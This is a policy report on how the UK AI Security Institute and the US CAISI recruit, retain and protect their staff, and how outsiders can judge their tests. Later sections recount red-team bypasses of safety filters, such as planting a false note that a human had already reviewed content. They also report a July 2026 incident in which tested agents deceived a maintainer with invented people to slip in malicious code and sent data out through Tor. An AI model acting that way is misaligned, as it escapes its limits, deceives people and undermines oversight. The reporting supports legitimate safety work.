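Employees of the American centre must be US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers at American companies and universities. Men born after 1959 must also have registered for the military draft. Recruits have to pass a drug test, which could exclude a researcher who uses cannabis legally under California law.

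AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff have to meet the usual nationality rules. For example, Xander Davies, who was leading the red team in May 2026, is American, according to The Indian Express.

Nationality matters again at the clearance stage. Before AISI can appoint anyone to the red team, that person needs a criminal record check and clearance under the baseline personnel security standard, the basic level for government staff. AISI also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the highest of the three, usually requires at least ten.

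Someone who moves to London for a 24-month appointment will therefore usually become eligible for the two lower levels just as her appointment ends, and has no realistic chance of Developed Vetting. AISI can still give her work that needs only baseline clearance. But if many of its best machine-learning researchers are new to the UK, they won't see the intelligence that gives a government tester its main advantage over a private one.

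An institute can partly work around newcomers' lack of clearance by pairing them with cleared domain experts, who turn classified concerns into tests that uncleared researchers can build and run. For this to work, the specialist teams need enough British residents, especially in cyber security and biology. Managers also need to consider who is allowed to read which material when they plan a project.

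The institute can shorten the delay from vetting by starting baseline checks and the visa application as soon as a candidate accepts, so that both run during her notice period. If a higher clearance will take longer, she can start on unclassified work, provided the job doesn't depend on a clearance she might fail to get.

### Shares and other conflicts of interest

Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British institute so that he could keep his post without a conflict of interest. This meant giving up any later gain in the company's value. The Indian Express reported that he called the choice "expensive" and said he had a mortgage.

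Few researchers can make that choice so easily. Shares in a private company have no open market, and the company often has to approve a sale, so a former employee may want to sell and be unable to. Until she can, the institute should put the same restrictions on her testing as it would for a secondee from that company.

In Britain the department must check for conflicts of interest, even when the Civil Service Commission approves the appointment. The Commission's 2024 review describes a policy under which recruits declare real or perceived conflicts to their director and agree how to handle them. The form it recommends for exceptions also has a section on conflicts, so officials should consider them before approving an appointment.

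US law generally makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. CAISI's staff have 30 days after joining to file their first financial disclosure report, but that is late to discover a conflict, because new hires have already left their previous jobs. A careful recruiter would ask about shares, options and promises of future work before making an offer.

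Conflicts can also arise near the end of a job. When DSIT's head of AI incubation was leaving for the Tony Blair Institute, the department told him to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve the institute for the rest of his time in government (DSIT, 2026). The equivalent for an AISI researcher leaving for an AI company would be to stop testing that company's models. The restriction should start when she begins talking to the company about a job, since she then has a reason to please it.

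### Speed against equal access

The case for exceptions is that experts can recognise a good AI researcher and hire her before a company does. Ordinary competition can be slow, and a panel of generalists might prefer a confident answer about teamwork to a better research record. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service struggles to recruit. Difficulty recruiting is not enough reason to drop competition, because an exception helps with people who would take the job but can't wait for it, and doesn't raise the salary or make the work more attractive.

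The objection to recruiting through personal contacts is that a public job should be open to everyone who could do it. If AISI's researchers approach people they know, they will mostly find others from the same companies and universities. This is unfair to good candidates without those contacts, and it can weaken the institute, because AISI needs people who know about educational testing, survey design and industrial control systems, and machine-learning researchers are unlikely to meet them at conferences.

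Patronage is the older worry. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) describes how critics accused the new Labour government of cronyism in the summer of 2024, after departments appointed several senior officials with links to the party. The Commission reviewed 550 exceptions that departments had approved themselves in July and August. It was largely satisfied with their processes, but found some cases in which the department hadn't properly explained why it chose the person.

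Political patronage seems unlikely in AISI's technical posts, where candidates must pass coding tests and a research interview. A more plausible danger is that researchers favour former colleagues or people who share their views on which AI risks matter. Technical tests don't prevent this, because equally skilled candidates can disagree about whether an institute should study loss of control or fraud.

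The existing safeguards answer part of the objection. Class Approvals limit the number and type of appointments, and require interviews and regular reports. The Civil Service Commission's *Operational transparency note November 2025* (2025) commits it to publishing individual exceptions at or above pay band 2 every month, and those under class or bulk approvals twice a year. Anyone can therefore see the names and job titles of AISI's better-paid temporary staff and question their appointments.

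There is less oversight below that level. A full audit in 2024–25 examined six recruitment campaigns and six exceptions for a whole department. DSIT received a "fair" rating, the middle of the three that departments got, but the sample is too small to reveal much about AISI. The Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 review, found that 52% of organisations had fully adopted the review's recommendations and 48% had partly adopted them. They had made least progress on approval forms, which are supposed to record why an exception was necessary.

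An institute could answer most of the remaining objection without much difficulty by advertising every post publicly for at least a week, even when it plans to use an exception, and giving all candidates for the same job the same technical test. Interviewers could declare which candidates they have worked with, and someone from outside the institute could join the final interview. DSIT could also publish how many exceptions AISI makes in total, counting every grade, which would show whether they remain rare without naming junior staff.

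The American route has a greater need for written test scores and a second technical expert who must agree to the choice. CAISI's notice describes only a check of each applicant's documents before the selecting official chooses, and does not commit CAISI to a technical test or an interview panel. An official could use that freedom to hire an excellent researcher within days, or to hire a friend who barely meets the minimum requirements. The two additions would make it much harder to hire the friend and might add only a few days.

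## Keeping researchers and protecting the institute's independence

A researcher who has passed the checks can still leave for a company that pays several times as much. The government can also change her boss, her department or her freedom to publish. Retention and independence are connected, because a scientist who gave up a company salary to do public-interest research has little reason to stay if she can't report what she finds.

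### Why AISI's chief scientist joined and left

Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons for moving. He thought safety research was progressing more slowly than AI itself, too slowly for companies to avoid the risks without governments helping them coordinate. He also expected to achieve more at AISI than in a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured AISI.

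Irving was also uneasy about his previous work, because safety research inside an AI company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He thought the arguments for doing it were often right but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

In 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the institute his favourite job so far and says he will continue to advise it. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical safety work because he thought it needed a company's models and computers. He now thinks only some projects do, such as those that require full access to the inside of a frontier model. He also thinks companies' safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of ideas.

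At the start of the two years, about 80% of his technical advising was on the narrow subject of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% of it was spread across most of AISI's research teams. He also found that government bureaucracy got in the way less over time, because good results persuaded officials to give AISI more freedom.

Irving was still advising AISI and encouraging people to apply for his old job when he wrote this, so he had reasons to be positive. Junior engineers facing London housing costs might describe AISI differently. Still, his account suggests that a founder can keep senior scientists partly by letting them choose their own research and giving them access to the officials who use it, though neither would have kept Irving in London. The American centre, CAISI, has offices in Washington and San Francisco,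 which should help it attract and keep people who want to live near the AI companies, although NIST requires its staff to work in person.

### Short stays and lost knowledge

American government technology teams use the term "tour of duty" for a planned short stay by someone who expects to return to a company or university. The US Digital Service, which began bringing engineers into federal agencies in 2014, hired people this way, usually for no more than four years. AISI's 24-month temporary appointments work similarly, whether or not the holders intend to leave.

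Short appointments attract people who would refuse a government career. These recruits bring recent knowledge of how companies train models, but any who hope to return to a company also have conflicts of interest.

Short stays increase the time an institute spends on hiring and training. An institute with 100 technical staff who each stay two years has to replace 50 of them a year, while one whose staff stay four years has to replace 25. If each appointment takes 80 staff hours of interviews, as in the earlier example, 50 appointments take 4,000 hours, which is more than two full-time employees work in a year. New staff also need time to learn the tests and get clearance. If this takes six months, it takes up a quarter of a two-year stay but an eighth of a four-year one.

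A single turnover rate doesn't show whether the people leaving have knowledge that is hard to replace. An institute could carry on after losing five research scientists, but not after losing the five engineers who know how its cyber ranges work. A founder should therefore record departures by job and length of service, and ask people why they are leaving.

It is probably best to hire research scientists on short terms, since their knowledge of new models goes out of date quickly anyway, and to give permanent posts to range engineers, security staff and at least one expert in each risk area. The institute should also stagger the end dates of the short terms. The 15 people AISI appointed by exception in 2025 will all finish within about seven months in 2027 unless AISI extends their terms. Having a leaver and her replacement overlap for two months would cost the institute two months' pay and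 could save much more.

A former scientist kept on as an adviser, as Irving has been at AISI, can help explain the institute's past decisions but won't repair a broken test at short notice. The arrangement may also create a conflict of interest, since Irving's non-profit works on a subject for which AISI gives grants. If the non-profit applied for a grant, he would have to stay out of the decision.

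### New leaders and a new department for AISI

AISI has had several leadership changes since summer 2025. That August, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. UK ministers said in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) that she would split her time between the two jobs and report to both the prime minister and the science secretary.

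In the autumn, Adam Beaumont became interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. He replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had moved to a more senior AI post in DSIT, AISI's parent department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the choice as a sign that AISI would concentrate on national security and work more closely with the intelligence agencies. There is little evidence that having a director from an intelligence agency made AISI more secretive. It published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* a few months after he arrived, and its results on Claude Mythos Preview the following April.

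A much larger change came in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT and AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that new organisations take 12 months to get going, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". He asked for a promise that AISI would keep its momentum. Ruth Anderson replied for the government that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would now attend Cabinet. That gives AISI's work more political weight, but doesn't address the disruption Tarassenko warned about.

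Some of the disruption is administrative. At the end of November, AISI still described itself on its website as part of the old department. AISI's testing doesn't appear to have slowed, since it published the "Zero Energy" results on 1 December. But its engineers may have begun that five-month project before the move.

Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By then Henry de Zoete was director, and by November he and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors.

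In little more than a year, AISI changed its director twice and lost its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer. It kept producing major results, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one or two people and has enough experienced staff below its top leaders. It is too early to know whether losing two senior technical leaders will affect what AISI chooses to research, because most of the work published in late 2026 began while they were there.

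### What AISI told the prime minister

On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* quotes their view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

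The directors used three years of AISI's research, along with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. At Anthropic, AI did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August, compared with less than 1% in February.

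They also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems do the checking, and an error that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors said that shortages of computing power and training data could slow this down, as could models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. They acknowledged that many of their figures were the developers' own estimates.

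The letter is good evidence that AISI can give a prime minister bad news, and it seems to have had some effect. On the day AISI published it, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it took both the letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The two came so close together that nobody can tell how much effect the letter had alone.

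But AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street. He might not have asked if the letter had criticised his policies. He has made human control of AI a main aim of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so a warning from AISI helps his case. An institute this close to a prime minister could be pressed to exaggerate a danger as well as to play it down. The directors repeatedly said they were uncertain, which suggests that this didn't happen here.

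### Departures at the American centre

The American centre has had a harder time keeping staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. The centre has since lost other staff, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which gives no number.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director and was gone within a week. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. His departure isn't in doubt, but the reason for it comes from press reports, not an official statement.

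If the reports are right, the case shows a risk in recruiting from AI companies. Selling shares and staying away from a former employer's models can resolve an ordinary conflict of interest, but these steps can't protect a recruit from a president's quarrel with that employer. A researcher thinking of leaving a company for the centre now has to consider how that company and the White House will get on after she leaves.

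Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to MeriTalk, but the government did not say why he was leaving. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which limits the time he can give to recruiting researchers or defending their work.

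### The halt in published evaluations

By the end of June the centre had reportedly received an order to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Senator Ted Budd cited reports of the order in a letter of 30 June, which his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Associated Press stated in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The evidence that publication stopped is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was ordered to stop. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

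Some results are too dangerous to publish, and Budd noted that the June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments of cyber capabilities with developers and researchers. But this doesn't explain why the centre would stop warning businesses about security flaws in Chinese models, work that Budd praised. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would still allow dangerous details to be withheld.

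Joint testing may offer some protection, because both institutes have the results and one government can't easily keep them secret without the other's agreement. The centre and AISI assessed Kimi K3 together. The results probably became public after the reported order, because NDTV was still describing the model as a new release in July.

Stopping researchers from publishing also makes them harder to keep. AISI asks applicants for published papers, and companies and universities do much the same. A scientist who spends two years on work that nobody outside government can see may find it harder to get her next job, so she has a reason to leave early.

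### No vacancies

None of the centre's six teams was hiring when NIST updated the careers page on 30 September 2026, the last day of the government's financial year. NIST gave no reason. Part of the centre's money came from a loan that ran out that day, so the centre may have been unable to afford new staff.

Hiring pauses are common in government, and a short one need not do much damage. A pause is more serious when people are leaving, because a team of four that loses two members and can't replace them may have to stop some of its tests. The pause also prevented researchers who became interested in the centre during the year's AI incidents from applying.

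### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information, citing an unnamed White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to a summary carried by CNA, the three would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

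In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Officially, the centre reports to NIST's director, and the government has announced no change.

Budd's letter gives some support to the anonymous accounts. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June to ask them to let the centre publish, although neither was officially in charge of it. He evidently believed they could decide this.

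On 20 November, DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026) that Cairncross was leaving his post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was to run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). Clayton also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. If the centre's officials do report to the cyber office, they may now answer to the director of national intelligence without anyone having decided that they should.

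### Loss of independence or gain in influence?

Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House could change or hold back findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter to justify secrecy, which leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

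Supporters argue that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. The White House official quoted by The Information said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The centre did lack influence where it was. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across government, and named the Commerce Department, but not the centre, as a participant.

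Both sides could be right, since officials can listen to the centre's scientists more while letting them say less in public. So far there is more evidence that the scientists are saying less in public than that officials are listening to them more. If Lutnick did bring in the White House officials in April, the centre stopped publishing while they were helping to manage it. The president has asked Congress for a larger budget for 2027, but in November the centre was still receiving $10 million a year. A permanent director and new job openings would be reasonable evidence that the move had helped.

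AISI also moved closer to its head of government in 2026, and it continued to publish. The main difference is that a British minister told Parliament where AISI was going and who would be responsible for it, while the public knows about the new American reporting line only from anonymous sources. If someone at the White House blocked a result, NIST's director would be officially responsible for a decision he hadn't made, and Congress wouldn't know whom to question.

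### Ways to protect an institute

A government that wants an independent institute can combine several protections. Each of them has a weakness.

| Protection | What it helps prevent | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | A minister closing the institute or changing its purpose alone | Appoint a compliant director or cut the budget |
| Fixed term for the director | Removal after an unwelcome result | Dismiss the director anyway, if the law allows it |
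| Duty to publish | Quiet suppression of findings | Classify the results or delay them |
| Independent board | Private pressure on one director | Choose friendly board members |
| Multi-year funding | Budget cuts as punishment | Reduce the budget in a later year |

Fixed terms are the weakest of these protections on their own. The US Commissioner of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the president can end it early, as Trump did in August 2025 when he dismissed Erika McEntarfer hours after the release of weak employment figures. A fixed term offers little protection without limits on dismissal. It also helps if someone other than the minister has to agree to the dismissal.

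Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility shows how the protections can work together. An Act of Parliament created it and requires it to produce the official economic forecasts, and the Chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its leaders. As a result, chancellors have had to announce budgets alongside forecasts that embarrassed them. AISI has no such Act. It has a chair and a vice-chair, but the government announced Leung's appointment itself, and Parliament has no power to block it.

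A duty to publish probably gives the most protection for the least effort, because a minister could adopt it as policy without waiting for a statute. The institute could promise to name every released model it has tested and to publish a summary within, say, 90 days of the test or the release, whichever comes later. The summary would leave out working attacks and recipes. If the institute withheld a whole result, it would tell a legislative committee, in private if necessary, what it had withheld and who had decided to withhold it. Developers may object that this would make them less willing to share models, so the rule should be in the access agreement from the start.

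AISI's funding is more secure than the American centre's because AISI has a four-year budget, while Congress decides the American centre's funding every year. DSIT never treated the four-year budget as binding, and AISI has since moved to another department, but a minister who wanted to cut the planned amount would at least have to do so openly.

Political support from the companies an institute tests can put pressure on it, as public funding can. OpenAI, for example, asked American policymakers to give the centre more money. This was not improper, but an institute shouldn't need a developer's political help to survive, and it is less likely to if its budget is secure.

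### The bills in Congress

The bill that has advanced furthest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with support from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 a week later. The bill would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

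The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre would get the money only if Congress also approved it in the yearly spending bills. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need.

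He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the limit is 15 and the centre could pay these experts at the high rates used for government executives. Fifteen such experts would make a large difference to a centre with about $10 million a year, but they would be too few if six teams each needed a senior specialist in more than two subjects.

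PolicyRisk's summary also describes requirements to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law and to report yearly to two congressional committees on the centre's budget, goals and talent shortages. Those reports would make it harder to leave the centre without a leader, or its vacancies unfilled, for long. But the centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had shared. If this rule covered test results, developers could block their publication. Congress could avoid this by protecting trade secrets and model details while letting the centre publish its own findings.

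The committee added research tasks to the bill. The centre would have to work on standards for AI agents, methods for understanding how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. The added tasks would increase its workload without increasing its authorised budget.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a more generous draft earlier in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop, and allow salaries above the normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Democrats, labour groups and AI safety advocates objected because it would also override many state AI laws. Some Republicans objected that its regulation could hold back innovation. The narrower bill leaves out the provision on state laws, which probably helps explain its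 unanimous vote.

In April, Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced another bill that deals with the centre, *H. R. 8516* (2026). It covers so many other subjects that the House sent it to several committees. A Senate bill would expand the authority to hire technical experts.

As of August, the latest action on the AI Security and Innovation Act was still the committee vote, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

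## Checking whether the institute can do its job

The leading bill in Congress would make the American centre report every year on its budget and vacancies. Legislators also need to know whether an institute's tests are good, but they usually can't repeat them because the tests are secret and many of the models are unreleased. They can look for evidence that the institute tests the right models in time, finds real faults and reports those faults to people who act on them.

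### Measures an outsider can use

| Measure | What the public can count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested before release | Named models with a published result | A quick check and a month's work both count as one |
| Days from access to result | Days from a model's announcement to publication | The institute may have had the model for weeks |
| Risk areas covered | Published results in each area | The most dangerous areas produce the fewest publications |
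| Faults that developers fixed | Fixes that the developer or the institute describes | Unfixed faults usually stay secret |
| Methods others reuse | Outside contributors to public software, and papers that use it | Popular software can still run a poor test |
| Decisions changed | Policies and warnings that cite a result | Officials may cite a result for something they had already decided |

Most of these figures measure how busy an institute is. Another institute could check the accuracy of its findings by preparing a model with a hidden ability and seeing whether the testers find it, much as in AISI's auditing game. Outsiders can also compare an institute's findings with what happens after a model is released. If the institute concludes that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack, and users show within a month that it can, the testers missed something. Neither AISI nor the American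 centre appears to publish a record of such misses.

### How many models the two institutes have tested

DSIT said in its July 2026 annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A minister had given Parliament the same figure the previous October, so it doesn't show how many AISI tested in between. The figure also combines tests done before and after release. A list of the frontier models an institute didn't get to test, such as Mythos 5.1 for AISI, would be more useful, because an institute could test 30 models and miss the most dangerous one.

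Raconteur, a business magazine, noted in January 2026 that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations, of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from late 2024. By 26 October 2026, AISI had posted more results on its website, including those for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of these concern cyber-attacks. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging AISI's work on chemical and biological weapons, partly because the details are dangerous.

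Speed is hard to measure from outside. AISI hasn't said when it got access to Mythos Preview, for example. Speed is easier to measure for open models, because testers and the public get them on the same day. For closed models, an institute could state in each report when it got access.

The public can identify only a few of the American centre's more than 40 evaluations. NIST's list of the centre's work includes the two joint tests with Britain in 2024, an evaluation of several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

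The DeepSeek evaluations are a good test of the centre's quality, because outsiders can download the models and try to reproduce the results. They deserve that scrutiny because the centre's mandate includes international competition, and its political superiors would welcome a finding that a Chinese model is weak or unsafe. AISI has since published its own cyber results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which outsiders can compare with the centre's. Neither evaluation shows how well the centre tests an unreleased American model, which is harder.

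### Faults that developers fixed

The most detailed public evidence comes from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described faults that the British and American institutes had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

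This is strong evidence of competence, because the attack needed people who understood both ordinary software security and AI agents. A team with only one of those skills would probably have stopped at the first conclusion and reported that the product was safe.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. In May 2025 it began attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforces its rules or trains its filters. Some of these weaknesses would have been hard for real attackers to find, because OpenAI had given AISI information about the design of the safeguards and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

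Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes faults in the filters that check conversations with its models. Testers got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the fault. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that the company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking that one attack.

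Both companies benefit from appearing open to scrutiny, and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorses their accounts without adding any figures. No independent party has published a check of the fixes. Still, a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products, so it is reasonable to believe that the institutes found the flaws the companies describe. The accounts don't include how many reports led to no change. An institute could publish each year how many flaws it reported, how many the developers fixed and how long the fixes took, without describing any flaw that can still be exploited.

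### Methods and decisions

DSIT calls AISI's Inspect software an international reference point for AI evaluation. DSIT is praising its own institute, but the software is public, so outsiders can check the claim by counting contributors from other organisations and published evaluations that use Inspect.

Evidence that a test changed a decision is rarer. The UK government promised that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* would "inform policy decisions", but this is only a statement of intent. The National Cyber Security Centre provided better evidence after the "Zero Energy" test, when it cited a particular result and told organisations to act differently. The US centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI models before the government buys them. Rejection of a model because of such a test would be clear evidence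 of influence, but neither body appears to have published a case.

### Who checks the institute's account of itself

DSIT's annual report sets no target for AISI. The department placed AISI's work under an aim called "technology you can trust", and the only indicator it listed for that aim was the share of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That figure doesn't measure how well AISI tests frontier models.

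No independent audit of AISI's scientific performance appears to be public. Parliament has asked questions in committee and in the Commons chamber, where MPs have mostly asked about the lack of compulsory rules. A committee that wanted to judge the tests could appoint two or three scientists with security clearance, let them choose ten evaluations at random, and ask them to read the transcripts and check the conclusions. The scientists could report publicly on the quality of the work without revealing how to make a weapon. AISI's move out of DSIT also gives its new department a chance to set better indicators.

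### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The system was part of AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

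In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

The 17 actions by Mythos 5 happened in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because AISI had disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. The runs also influenced each other, since some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI couldn't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

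The behaviour started on Saturday 25 July, but the alert didn't come until the following Tuesday. Once staff saw it, they stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that the worst sequence lasted 34.5 hours. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", but this is accurate only for the response after staff saw the alert.

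### The containment skills AISI was missing

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. These setup errors explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

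AISI already had people who understood containment. In March it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can escape their test environments, and on 7 July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration errors. A week before the alert, it published a study of cheating in which a model misused the open internet. The incident looks more like a failure to apply this expertise to a routine test than a lack of it. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

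A founder can draw staffing lessons from this. The institute needs network engineers who can let an agent reach one download site and block everything else. Someone has to watch long runs live, including at weekends, using software that can stop an agent automatically. A second tester should confirm that a task has a legitimate solution before any model attempts it. Someone outside the test team should have to approve internet access, because researchers who want a realistic result have a reason to allow too much.

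AISI's general security monitoring worked, but it wasn't designed to follow an evaluation. In response to that summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

AISI also lost testing time because of poor containment. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only at the start of October that most evaluation activity could resume. By then, with help from the NCSC, AISI had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. Staff from several teams had spent about two months on this work, which would have taken less time and not disrupted the testing schedule if AISI had planned it earlier.

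### How open AISI was about it

AISI published its account and a technical report a week after discovering the incident. It described its own mistakes in some detail, which is unusual for a government body dealing with a security failure. It had already notified GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, and contacted other people affected. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

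In October AISI published another study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts too, though it has an interest in how people explain its model's behaviour. AISI had said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. No such review had appeared on AISI's list of publications by 26 October, so the public still depended mainly on AISI's account of its own failure.

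AISI's openness also made the test useful to other people. On 28 September it published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks took place in simulations this time, and AISI would have found it harder to explain why anyone should worry about the result if it had kept the July incident secret.

### Does testing make companies look safer than they are?

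A company can mention government testing when it launches a model, and customers may take this as approval even if the testers found serious faults. The institute then lends the company credibility even though it cannot stop the release.

Ministers can gain credibility in the same way. When an MP asked in May 2026 what the government was doing to make sure companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan named AISI first, according to Westminster Brief. When another MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, he pointed to existing regulation and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots. Testing can help a government put off legislation, because ministers can point to something they are already doing.

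The best argument for testing without the power to block a launch is that testing has made products safer. OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent protected its users whether or not the American centre could have blocked the launch. An institute without that power can also publish its findings in plain terms. Its access agreements could require any company that advertises a government test to let the institute publish a summary of the results. Companies would then lose most of the benefit of using the institute's name to hide a bad result.

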